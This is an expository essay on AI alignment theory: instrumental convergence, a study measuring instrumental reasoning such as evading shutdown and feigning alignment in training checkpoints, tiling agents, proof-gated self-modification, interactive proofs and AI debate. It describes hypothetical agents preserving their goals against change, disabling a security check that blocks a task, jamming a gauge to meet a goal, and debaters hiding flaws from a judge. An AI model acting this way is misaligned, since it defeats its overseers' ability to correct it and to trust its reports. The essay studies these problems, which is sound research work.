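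Simple goals can be modest too. Gallow supposes that Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any time spent gathering resources would delay the milk. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use unlimited resources to check repeatedly that it had made them, if it had nothing better to do with those resources. Arbital allows that an agent with a limited task and a penalty for affecting the world too much could avoid this, but engineers would have to build it that way deliberately.

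Nobody plans to give a machine random desires, and Gallow sets aside the possibility that training Sia for a task would make it want to do that task. To predict what a particular system will seek, we need to know which goals its training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by counting all possible goals.

### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Gallow thinks keeping one's goals is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it gets whichever prize it prefers, so it compares the better of two outcomes with a single one, as the robot does at the fork. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

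Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this item, arguing that instrumental rationality, which concerns taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose that on Monday the chess robot wants to play chess, and on Tuesday it gives up that goal. From then on, it can't be failing to take the means to that goal, because it no longer has the goal. Changing a goal is therefore different from keeping it and neglecting to pursue it.

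The robot, however, decides to make the change while it still wants to play chess. If it can foresee that the change will lead to fewer games, it is acting against its current goal. Southan and colleagues may be right that abandoning a goal is not irrational in itself, but a system that chooses each action by forecasting how many games of chess will follow would still reject the change. The timing problem is more relevant to systems that don't make such forecasts, or that lose their goals gradually without deciding to.

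Even Omohundro allowed exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and the agent never expected to use it. It might also make itself value revenge, and show others that it had done so, to deter them from attacking it. Both changes serve the goals the agent already has, so someone who knew those goals could still predict them.

### Whether capable agents maximise expected utility

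Omohundro's case for the drives relies on the claim that a self-improving AI would end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility, always choosing the action with the best average result. In his talk, he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could keep travelling in circles, using up money and energy without getting anywhere better. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself.

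*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines this argument. A theorem shows that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions. It can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). Its preference between two options stays the same if both are combined with the same chance of a third (independence). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided A is likely enough (continuity). To complete the argument, one must show that an agent that violates any of these conditions will accept a series of trades certain to leave it worse off.

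Theorists have described such trades for the first three conditions but not for continuity. Bales considers an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, or one in a trillion. The agent is not certain to lose by paying, even if doing so seems excessive, because it might otherwise have ended up with C. Bales concludes that the argument fails as it stands, though a modified version might succeed.

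The damage to instrumental convergence is limited, because the robot at the fork only needs to prefer some endings to others and act on that preference. An agent that broke the continuity condition might even seek more resources than an expected utility maximiser would, because it would always be willing to give up something else for another tiny reduction in the risk of C. Bales's more important point is that predictions may depend more on which goals an AI develops, if any, than on a formal model of how it makes decisions.

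### Sixteen versions of one language model

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looks for evidence about the goals that training produces by examining how a real model changes during training. The model is OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding and rewards correct ones. Alparslan and colleagues thought instrumental goals were likely to appear in this last stage because it directly trains the model to achieve an objective.

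They gave 16 versions the same 76 tasks from a test called InstrumentalEval. The tasks covered six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

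The rate was 25.0% after the model learned from examples and 38.2% after the comparisons. It reached 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the final version. A larger model from the same family went from 35.5% after learning from examples to 22.4% at the end.

With only 76 tasks, each answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little. The overall fall is harder to dismiss as chance. Alparslan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015 in their abstract and 0.009 in their main text for the same test, but a simple count also suggests that the fall wasn't chance. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

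The scoring is a weaker part of the study. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 69% of answers on average and 88% for the final version, but only 55% at step 200. Two judges who each labelled 46% of answers instrumental at random would agree about half the time, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. The study also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the later versions reasoned for longer before answering, the judges may have seen less of their answers.

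The wording of the tasks doesn't seem to explain the fall. Of the 76 prompts, 41 described the behaviour in openly harmful terms. Harmful language and two other features of the wording accounted for only 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall remained when Alparslan and colleagues removed a pattern in the scores linked to harmful wording.

The fall counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to such reasoning, but it is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence. A model that answers a single mathematics problem gains nothing by surviving afterwards or acquiring another computer, so the thesis gives no reason to expect training on such problems to teach it to seek either. The early rise is also weak evidence in favour because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a high score means that the reasoning appeared in an answer, not that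 the model had a corresponding goal.

A better test would give many unrelated goals to agents that can act over long periods. Suppose an agent repairing a program disables a security check that is blocking its work. It has used a means to the goal it was given, which fits Omohundro's prediction that intelligent systems would treat barriers as problems to solve. But this may only be persistence in one task. The case for convergence would be stronger if agents with very different tasks sought the same means, and stopped seeking them when they were no longer useful.

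Experimenters could also announce that they will switch the agent off once it finishes the repair. An agent that cares only about the repair has no reason to object, but one whose goal extends beyond it does. Either agent might disable the security check. People could protect themselves from the first agent by looking for barriers between it and its task, but with the second they would also have to worry about resources and controls unrelated to the task.

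## Approving a successor by reasoning about its design

Deep Blue's programmers trusted it because they knew its design. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) and Fallenstein and Soares (2015) based trust in a more capable agent on this kind of knowledge. In their view, a parent should approve a successor because of how it chooses actions, not which actions it will choose.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents then build others like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A *tiling* agent could pass on its goals through many successors, even if each was better than the last at achieving them, but it first needs good grounds for approving a successor.

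### Why expected utility theory fails here

Suppose a parent is choosing a program to run a pumping station. Under the usual theory of rational choice, it should pick the program with the highest expected utility, or best average result:

EU(program) = Σ P(s) × U(s, program(s))

The sum covers every situation s that the program might meet. P(s) is the probability of that situation, program(s) is the action the program would take in it, and U is the value of taking that action there. The parent would have to fill in the program's action for every situation, even if there were a billion of them.

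If the parent knows that the successor shares its goal and always takes the best action, it can replace U(s, program(s)) with the highest value that any action has in situation s. The sum then no longer refers to specific actions, but to calculate it the parent must still find the best action in every situation, which is the work it wanted the successor to do. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* classes this method, known as backward induction, as naive.

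Guessing the successor's actions instead would not tell the parent how well the successor would do. An amateur who forecasts Deep Blue's moves has the same problem. If she averages her own valuations of the moves, weighted by the probability she gives each one, she estimates the performance of RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random from her forecast, rather than the performance of Deep Blue.

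She can know, without analysing any position, that a player who always makes the best move does at least as well as any other. Expected utility theory can't represent someone who knows this general fact but not the values of particular moves, because it assumes logical omniscience. Researchers therefore turned to agents that prove general statements about their successors.

### A rule that covers every action

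Suppose the pumping station has a tank that is safe while the water is between 2 and 8 metres deep. The inflow adds between 0.5 and 1.5 metres an hour, and the successor decides how many metres of water, b, to release. Its goal, G, is for the depth to be in the safe range at the end of the hour. The successor takes action b only if it has proved that b leads to G. If it can't find a proof for any action, it closes all the valves, including the inflow, so the depth doesn't change.

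If the water is 7.2 metres deep and the successor releases b metres, the depth an hour later will be between 7.7 − b and 8.7 − b metres. The successor can therefore prove that any release from 0.7 to 5.7 metres leads to G. It might choose 3.1 metres because farms downstream need the water.

The parent knows none of this when it decides whether to approve the successor. But it can see from the successor's code that:

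*For every b, if the successor takes b, then it is provable that b leads to G.*

The parent must also establish that such proofs are reliable:

*For every b, if it is provable that b leads to G, then b leads to G.*

It can then conclude:

*For every b, if the successor takes b, then b leads to G.*

Since closing the valves is also safe, the parent can approve the successor. Logicians write "for every b" as ∀b and "it is provable that" as □, so the statement about reliability becomes ∀b: □(b → G) → (b → G).

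"For every" is a *quantifier*, and b appears only in statements that begin with a quantifier. The parent never replaces b with 3.1 or any other number, so it never predicts a particular action. Arbital presents this as the form Vingean reflection takes in the theory of tiling agents.

The parent could easily work out the safe releases for a single tank itself. For a network of a thousand connected tanks, the successor might find proofs with millions of steps that the parent would never have time to discover. The parent's own argument would not need to be any longer, and the parent could still be sure that every action the successor took was safe, even though it could not have found those actions itself.

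This argument guarantees safety but not usefulness, since a successor that only ever closed the valves would also pass. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that has a *fallback* action for each situation, which may be to do nothing, but can try to improve on it. A *suggester*, an intelligent component that the agent doesn't fully trust, proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't.

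This agent uses expected utility but avoids the earlier problem, because it checks proofs based on a definition of expected utility and never has to calculate the expected utility of a particular action. The results can be uncertain, since the proof is about their average. If the definition is right, even a foolish suggester cannot make the agent do worse on average than its fallback.

Checking each proposal as it arrives resembles an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier checks a powerful prover. But a parent must approve a successor of this kind before the successor has proposed anything. The parent must show that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's own, and that anything the successor does instead is at least as good as that fallback. For the second part, the parent again needs to know that whatever the successor can prove is true.

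### Trusting one's own proofs

By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. A parent agent therefore can't prove in general that a successor with the same proof system is reliable. Assuming that it is reliable isn't safe either, because an agent that trusts its later self without grounds can postpone a task forever. If it has to press a button at some point, it can put this off each day, trusting its later self to do it.

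Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In one, the parent uses a stronger proof system than its successor's, with the added assumption that the successor's proofs are reliable. But each successor then has a weaker system than its parent, so an agent that starts with seven such assumptions can justify only seven rewrites this way.

The more promising solution uses an endless series of proof systems. Each system can prove that the next is reliable, but only for statements that a computer-checkable condition holds at all times, such as "the water is within the safe range at every hour". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Löb's theorem therefore restricts simple safety guarantees less than it first seems to, provided a computer could in principle simulate the agent's surroundings.

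### What a guarantee leaves open

A valid proof can still lead to a flood if its premises are wrong. Suppose the inflow can vary by 2 metres, not half a metre. When the water is 7.2 metres deep, a successor that wants to save water will always release exactly 0.7 metres, leaving no margin for error, and the water could then rise to 9.5 metres. The parent and successor had both accepted the wrong description of the tank, and greater skill at finding proofs would not help the successor notice the mistake.

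The machine may also stop following its program, for instance if water reaches the computer. Fallenstein and Soares's model includes a probability that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings breaks down, after which the agent's rule no longer describes what it does. The parent has to value this case separately.

The goal can be wrong too. If engineers define G by the reading on a depth gauge, the successor can achieve it by jamming the gauge at 5 metres while the tank overflows. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* warns that an agent built to optimise its own observations might become superintelligent but would be unlikely to serve human interests.

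Goals about the world itself are also hard to specify. The agenda gives the example of rating a system by how much diamond its surroundings contain after it acts, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. If the agent models the world in terms of atoms, engineers might be able to find the atoms in its model. If it uses quantum physics instead, they need another way to specify which parts of the model count as diamond.

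Demski and Garrabrant use the term *robust delegation* for the wider problem of getting a more intelligent successor to reliably pursue one's goals. Even with a proof that the successor will reason well towards the goal G, people still have to decide what G should be.

### Whether proof is a good model of reasoning

MIRI's announcement of the 2015 report called it unlikely that real agents would prove everything before they act, but defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they think it suits source code, which is what a parent has to examine. People already use formal logic when they need very reliable software, such as an aircraft's autopilot.

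They also expect some of the same difficulties to arise without proofs. Christiano and others designed a system that used probabilities to try to avoid Löb's theorem, but it could put off a task forever in almost the same way as a proof-based system.

A more serious limitation is that the parent has to be able to read the successor's rule in its code. The developers of a neural network write the code that trains it, but not the rule by which the finished network chooses its actions, and they can't simply read that rule off the network's numbers. Deep Blue's programmers would have noticed a reversed sign in the scoring code, but a trained network has no line of code where its developers could see the same mistake in what it learned to pursue.

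Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, discussed this problem with a reader who hoped for looser guarantees about systems whose algorithm nobody knows. The reader thought a system's general method of learning could stay fixed while the system became very powerful. Demski was more pessimistic, because nobody knows how to rule out agents inside such a system that have their own opinions about self-improvement. Knowing where training would end up after unlimited time would not settle this, because interesting learning systems would take too long to get there.

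### Trust without formal proof

*Seeking Collaborators* was a call for people to join Demski's project on trust. Many others had worked on tiling, but Demski knew of nobody else who still did. The project is about when AI systems would preserve their own safety properties, when people can justifiably trust AI, and whether an AI would interfere with people's decisions about it. Demski thought the theory needed much more work before it could yield practical advice that wasn't obvious.

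By then Demski had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski expected that results about probabilities could be strong enough. He also thought proving safety properties of a whole system was better than trying to prove that every action is safe. But the system that put off its task forever shows that avoiding the theorem is not enough to make it safe for an agent to trust itself.

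An agent that reasons with probabilities must be able to form beliefs about agents like itself. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed *reflective oracles* for this purpose. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1, then does the opposite of the answer. No definite answer can be right, but the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

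A parent with such an oracle could ask what its successor would do in any situation. *Seeking Collaborators* rejects this as a solution to Vingean reflection, because it's easy to trust someone when you can foresee everything they'll do. The oracle lets an agent reason consistently about itself, but only by giving it foresight that doesn't seem feasible in the real world.

### Trusting a choice not yet made

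In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. An agent may fail to trust its later self even if they have the same goals. Suppose a government promises to retaliate if anyone attacks it. Retaliation would be costly and would not undo the attack, so a government that decided after being attacked would do nothing. Potential attackers know this, so the government would like to bind its later self in advance.

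Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew its situation. Such an agent should have less need to bind itself.

In one of their two versions, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If the results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, it has no reason to modify itself, because it could have chosen a policy with the same outward behaviour as its modified self. This result has little to do with trust, because the agent has already decided everything its later self will do, as in the billion-action sum.

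In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then has to press one again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red the other time, it should choose red now, although it would earn more by binding itself to press green both times. To prove that such an agent won't modify itself, one has to assume that it doesn't face problems like this.

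Demski and colleagues first prove such a result from a broad assumption that the agent has no coordination problems. They criticise this proof because it bases the agent's trust on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. In their main result, the agent knows the rule it will use to decide but not which action the rule will produce.

Suppose an agent could commit on Monday to one of three routes for Tuesday, worth 3, 5 and 8 points to it. If it commits, it gets at most 8 points. If it waits until Tuesday, its decision rule will pick the best route, so it has nothing to gain by committing early. This holds even if the agent doesn't know on Monday which route it will choose.

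However, the agent has to value its unknown choice at 8 points or more. If it doubted its later judgment and valued that choice at only 7 points, it would commit to the route worth 8. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent has to judge the quality of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. The proof also assumes that each modification changes what the agent does in only one situation, whereas a real successor might differ from its parent in almost every situation.

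*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the requirement about value. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most 1 point, it expects to gain at most 1 point by binding itself. The paper argues that this error averages out to zero as the agent learns from repeated choices. This learning helps less with a successor that takes over permanently, because the parent must decide before it sees the long-term results. Demski and colleagues expect any realistic theorem to face this limit.

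### One learner trusting another

Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory. Demski's current model, described in the mentor profile *Abram Demski* from MATS, a research training programme, is meant to more closely resemble what happens at leading AI companies. It uses *logical induction*, a theory of reasoners that lack logical omniscience. Such a reasoner treats its degrees of belief as prices for bets, including bets on mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. These prices can be inconsistent, but no simple, quickly computed betting strategy can exploit them forever.

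In Demski's model, one such reasoner represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. Demski asks when the first should trust the second. Both keep learning rather than relying on a fixed list of proofs, and the first can't work out in advance what the second will conclude.

This describes people's position better than the tank does, but it makes a guarantee harder to get. The theory of logical induction describes how beliefs behave in the long run, but a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. People who must decide now whether to trust an AI can't wait for the long run. If they can't establish enough about how it learns, they may have to rely on its past results instead.

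### Changes that must carry proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) returns to formal proof but requires people to trust only a small proof checker. It considers *reflective* systems, which can inspect and modify themselves. Programmers normally assume that replacing 1 + 2 with 3 won't change what a program does. If a program can examine its own text and change the rules that run it, even this replacement may be unsafe, and researchers largely gave up on giving programs such freedom. Amin thinks it is worth trying again because proof checkers have become practical and language models can propose both a change and a proof that the change is acceptable.

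A system of this kind has a *proposer*, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, and a *gate*, which accepts a change only if it comes with the required evidence. Nobody has to trust the proposer or understand how it found the change. This is much like Fallenstein and Soares's suggester with its fallback, except that the gate can leave the system as it was.

Amin built an example in which a program can change the interpreter, the software that runs it. A gate accepts a change only if the proof checker Lean verifies a proof that every program that already worked will still give the same result. In the interpreter's notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 plus 2. One change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The gate accepts it because programs that already worked, such as (+ 1 2), still give the same result. Another change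 would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because (+ 1 2) would become 6, so no valid proof can exist.

The system can change the gate's requirements, but only through another gate one level up. The core of the proof checker stays the same. This avoids much of the difficulty with Löb's theorem, because the system never has to prove that its own checker is reliable. People trust the checker for other reasons, such as its being small enough to inspect.

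The gate checks whether a change breaks what already works, not whether the change is a good idea. A change that made (2 3 4) equal to 2 + 3 + 4, or 9, would preserve all the old results just as multiplication does. If the programmers wanted multiplication, they would have to include it in the gate's requirements. This takes one more line for an interpreter, but for a successor that is to run a country's water supply, they would have to write down everything they want from it that they aren't willing to leave to the proposer.

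## Interactive proofs, where a weak verifier checks a powerful prover

Amin's gate accepts a change only if it comes with a complete written proof. Many true claims have no known proof short enough to write down, but a weak agent may still be able to establish them by questioning a stronger one. On this view, people can check a more capable agent's claim without understanding the agent, knowing its design or believing that it means well, as long as they ask questions that no agent could keep answering successfully if the claim were false.

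*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) made this idea precise. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power claims that a statement is true. A verifier exchanges messages with the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible.

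*Completeness* means that if the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules will almost certainly convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier. Many textbooks require only a 2/3 chance of accepting a true statement and at most a 1/3 chance of accepting a false one, because the verifier can reduce the chance of error by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result.

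Soundness holds against every possible prover, including one that uses strategies nobody has imagined. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier, which they call B, need not trust the prover or know its program: "It is enough for B to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses."

### Questions the prover cannot foresee

*Interactive proofs*, a draft textbook chapter from Princeton, shows that without randomness, a verifier who questions a prover can establish only what a short written proof could. If the verifier chooses its questions by a fixed rule, the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down, and the verifier can check the transcript like any other written proof.

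In the chapter's example of a random test, Marla claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in the left cup. Marla then tastes both and says which is which. If she can't tell them apart, her chance of being right 50 times in a row is about one in a quadrillion. Arthur ends up convinced, although he still can't taste the difference and doesn't know how Marla does it.

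Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, applied the same idea to a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Writing down the right renumbering proves that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that no renumbering works is much harder, because even a graph with 20 points has more than two quintillion possible renumberings, and theorists knew of no short written proof that would work for every non-isomorphic pair.

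In the interactive proof, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover. The prover has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the renumbered graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so even a superintelligence would be right only half the time. A false claim that the graphs are not isomorphic has less than one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds.

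This test is useless if the prover can see the coin. But Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that every claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees each toss as soon as the verifier makes it. For graphs without symmetries, the new proof works by counting. Two non-isomorphic graphs with n points have 2 × n! renumbered versions between them, whereas two isomorphic graphs have only n!. The verifier announces a random condition that few graphs meet and that the prover couldn't predict, then asks for a renumbered version that meets it. The prover succeeds noticeably more often when it has twice as many versions to choose from.

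### Checking a sum without adding it up

The graph proof solves only one problem, but the *sumcheck protocol* can be used for a very wide range of them. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a huge number of values without the verifier adding them up. A small example uses the formula

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁x₂ + x₁ + 3

with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 16 when each variable can be 0 or 1. This is true, because the four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6. The verifier could easily add these up, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values.

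The verifier first asks the prover for g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) as a formula in x₁. The correct answer is 4x₁ + 6. This formula gives 6 when x₁ is 0 and 10 when x₁ is 1, which add up to 16 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.

The prover sends g(5, x₂) as the formula 10x₂ + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 18, adding up to 26. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, where the formula gives 78. The verifier then computes g(5, 7) directly from the original formula, also gets 78, and accepts.

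Suppose a prover claims instead that the total is 17. It can't send 4x₁ + 6, because the verifier would see that its values add up to 16. It has to send a different formula, such as 5x₁ + 6.

| Step | Claimed total 16 | Claimed total 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's first formula | 4x₁ + 6 | 5x₁ + 6 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 11 = 17 |
| Value at the random number 5 | 26 | 31 |
| Prover's second formula | 10x₂ + 8 | 15x₂ + 8 |
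| Values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 18 = 26 | 8 + 23 = 31 |
| Value at the random number 7 | 78 | 12 (113 − 101) |
| Verifier's own value of g(5, 7) | 78, so it accepts | 78, so it rejects |

The verifier accepts only formulas of the form ax + b. Two different formulas of this form can agree for at most one of the 101 numbers, because 101 is prime. In the first round, the verifier therefore has at most a 1/101 chance of picking a number for which the false formula gives the right value. If it does, the prover can answer truthfully from then on, and the verifier will accept the false total. Otherwise, the prover must defend another false claim in the second round, again with at most a 1/101 chance of success. The verifier therefore accepts the false total with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%. Running the protocol five times with new random numbers reduces this to about three in a billion.

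The prover must send its formula before it learns which number the verifier will pick. If it knew that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 60x₁ + 29. Modulo 101, the values of this formula at 0 and 1 add up to 17, and its value at 5 is the correct 26, so the prover could tell the truth for the rest of the conversation.

Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, shows that the chance of the verifier accepting a false claim is at most the sum of the highest powers of each variable, divided by the size of the number system. With 100 variables, each at most cubed, and a number system whose size is a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, that chance is below one in 10²⁷. The verifier reads 100 short formulas and evaluates g once. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a version of the security argument checked with the proof assistant Isabelle.

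### How much a weak verifier can check

Sumcheck is so widely useful because logic can be turned into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A list of requirements then becomes a formula that equals 1 for every combination of choices that meets them all and 0 for every other, so the sum of its values is the number of solutions. To show that some timetable meets all of a school's requirements, a prover only has to write one down, but it can also convince a verifier that no such timetable exists by using sumcheck to prove that the sum is 0.

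Most theorists had not expected this. According to Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, they generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little more than short written proofs could. In late 1989, Noam Nisan emailed colleagues a surprising result about proofs with several provers and left for a holiday in South America. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course, dates the result to 27 November. By 13 December, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had a version for a single prover, which could verify solution counts like the one for timetables. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their technique to prove that

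IP = PSPACE.

*IP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, however long it takes. *PSPACE* includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. The first player can win such a game if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player has won. Shamir turned "there is" into a sum and "for every" into a product. Products quickly make the formulas too long to send, so he added variables to keep them short.

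A prover that had worked out perfect play could therefore convince a poor player that the first player wins, without teaching them to play any better. However intelligent it was, it could not convince them of a false result except by extraordinary luck. This assurance is stronger than a chess program's rating because it doesn't depend on the prover's past behavior.

The theorem also means that no prover, not even one with infinite computing power, can provide interactive proofs for problems outside PSPACE. This is because, for any given verifier, a computer with polynomial memory could work out the best possible prover's answers. Making the prover more powerful than such a computer doesn't help it convince this kind of verifier of anything more.

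The theorem doesn't limit the prover's work, however, so honest proving can take an impractical amount of computation. To prove that a timetable problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has no solution, the prover in the known protocol has to add up about 10³⁰ values. According to the textbook chapter, whether a weaker prover would be enough is an open problem. A real AI system has limited computing power, so it may establish that an answer is right and still be unable to prove it to the verifier. For more modest computations, researchers have since designed *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the prover does little more work than finding the answer requires, and the verifier does far less.

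### Debate and human judgment

At the end of the sumcheck protocol, the verifier has to compute g(5, 7), a value that wasn't part of the original sum. It can do this because it has a formula for g. Many questions people would want to ask a superhuman adviser depend on human judgment, and nobody has a formula for that. A lawyer can judge whether a passage in a contract is acceptable, but that judgment isn't defined at a point like (5, 7).

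Computer scientists treat such a source of answers as an *oracle*, which one can consult but not look inside. Lund and colleagues pointed out that their result doesn't carry over to arbitrary oracles. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that does carry over. Two AI systems, usually named Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system made the most useful true statements, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

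They illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 in the first half of the range and 11 in the second. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and Bob points to the second half, which contains only 10. Alice then has to split that half in two, and Bob again picks the part with the wrong count. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91. The judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules for Bob. For a range up to a 300-digit number, about a thousand splits are enough, even though nobody could test every number in it.

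If Alice's count is correct, Bob has no error to point out. So the judge's decision is evidence about the whole count, even though the judge has checked only one number and some addition.

Irving and colleagues show that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, as interactive proofs can. A debate has the same form as a board game, because Alice must have a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on. With an oracle, the judge can wait until the end and consult it about the one remaining disagreement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits.

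Perfect play is a strong assumption. If Bob overlooks the false half, or helps Alice by ignoring it, the judge will accept the wrong count. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. They also worry that people may reject a true argument because it contradicts what they already believe. Training could also cycle, with both systems learning to be honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then becoming dishonest again.

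They also describe a difficulty that better judges would not remove. Suppose Alice is supposed to simulate 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. Bob can't identify an impossible toss, because each one could have come up heads. The whole sequence is extremely unlikely, but a debate that narrows down to a single step would not reveal this. In a debate about a forecast, Alice could likewise choose a series of individually plausible events that leads to almost any outcome.

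### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

The original theory of debate allows both systems unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires an honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited time. Roughly, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation that includes human judgments, and the other, Bob, names the first wrong step, which the judge checks. For example, if Alice has written a long contract and checked it passage by passage, a lawyer may need to read only the passage Bob objects to.

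This works when Alice can write out every step in a form a person can check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written-out steps can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own computation is short. Alice could instead break the question into a few smaller ones and then break down only the part Bob disputes, as in the debate about primes, but Bob must then know which part is wrong.

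In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when Bob doesn't know where the flaw is. In an *obfuscated argument*, the dishonest side divides its case into many parts in a way that keeps either side from finding the flaw. Suppose a number N is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor of N. Bob can quickly show that N isn't prime, because there are fast tests that don't require finding a factor, but Bob can't tell which range contains one. Bob has to guess at every split, and the chance of guessing right every time soon becomes negligible. The judge could run one of the fast tests in this case, but would have no similar test for an argument about economic policy.

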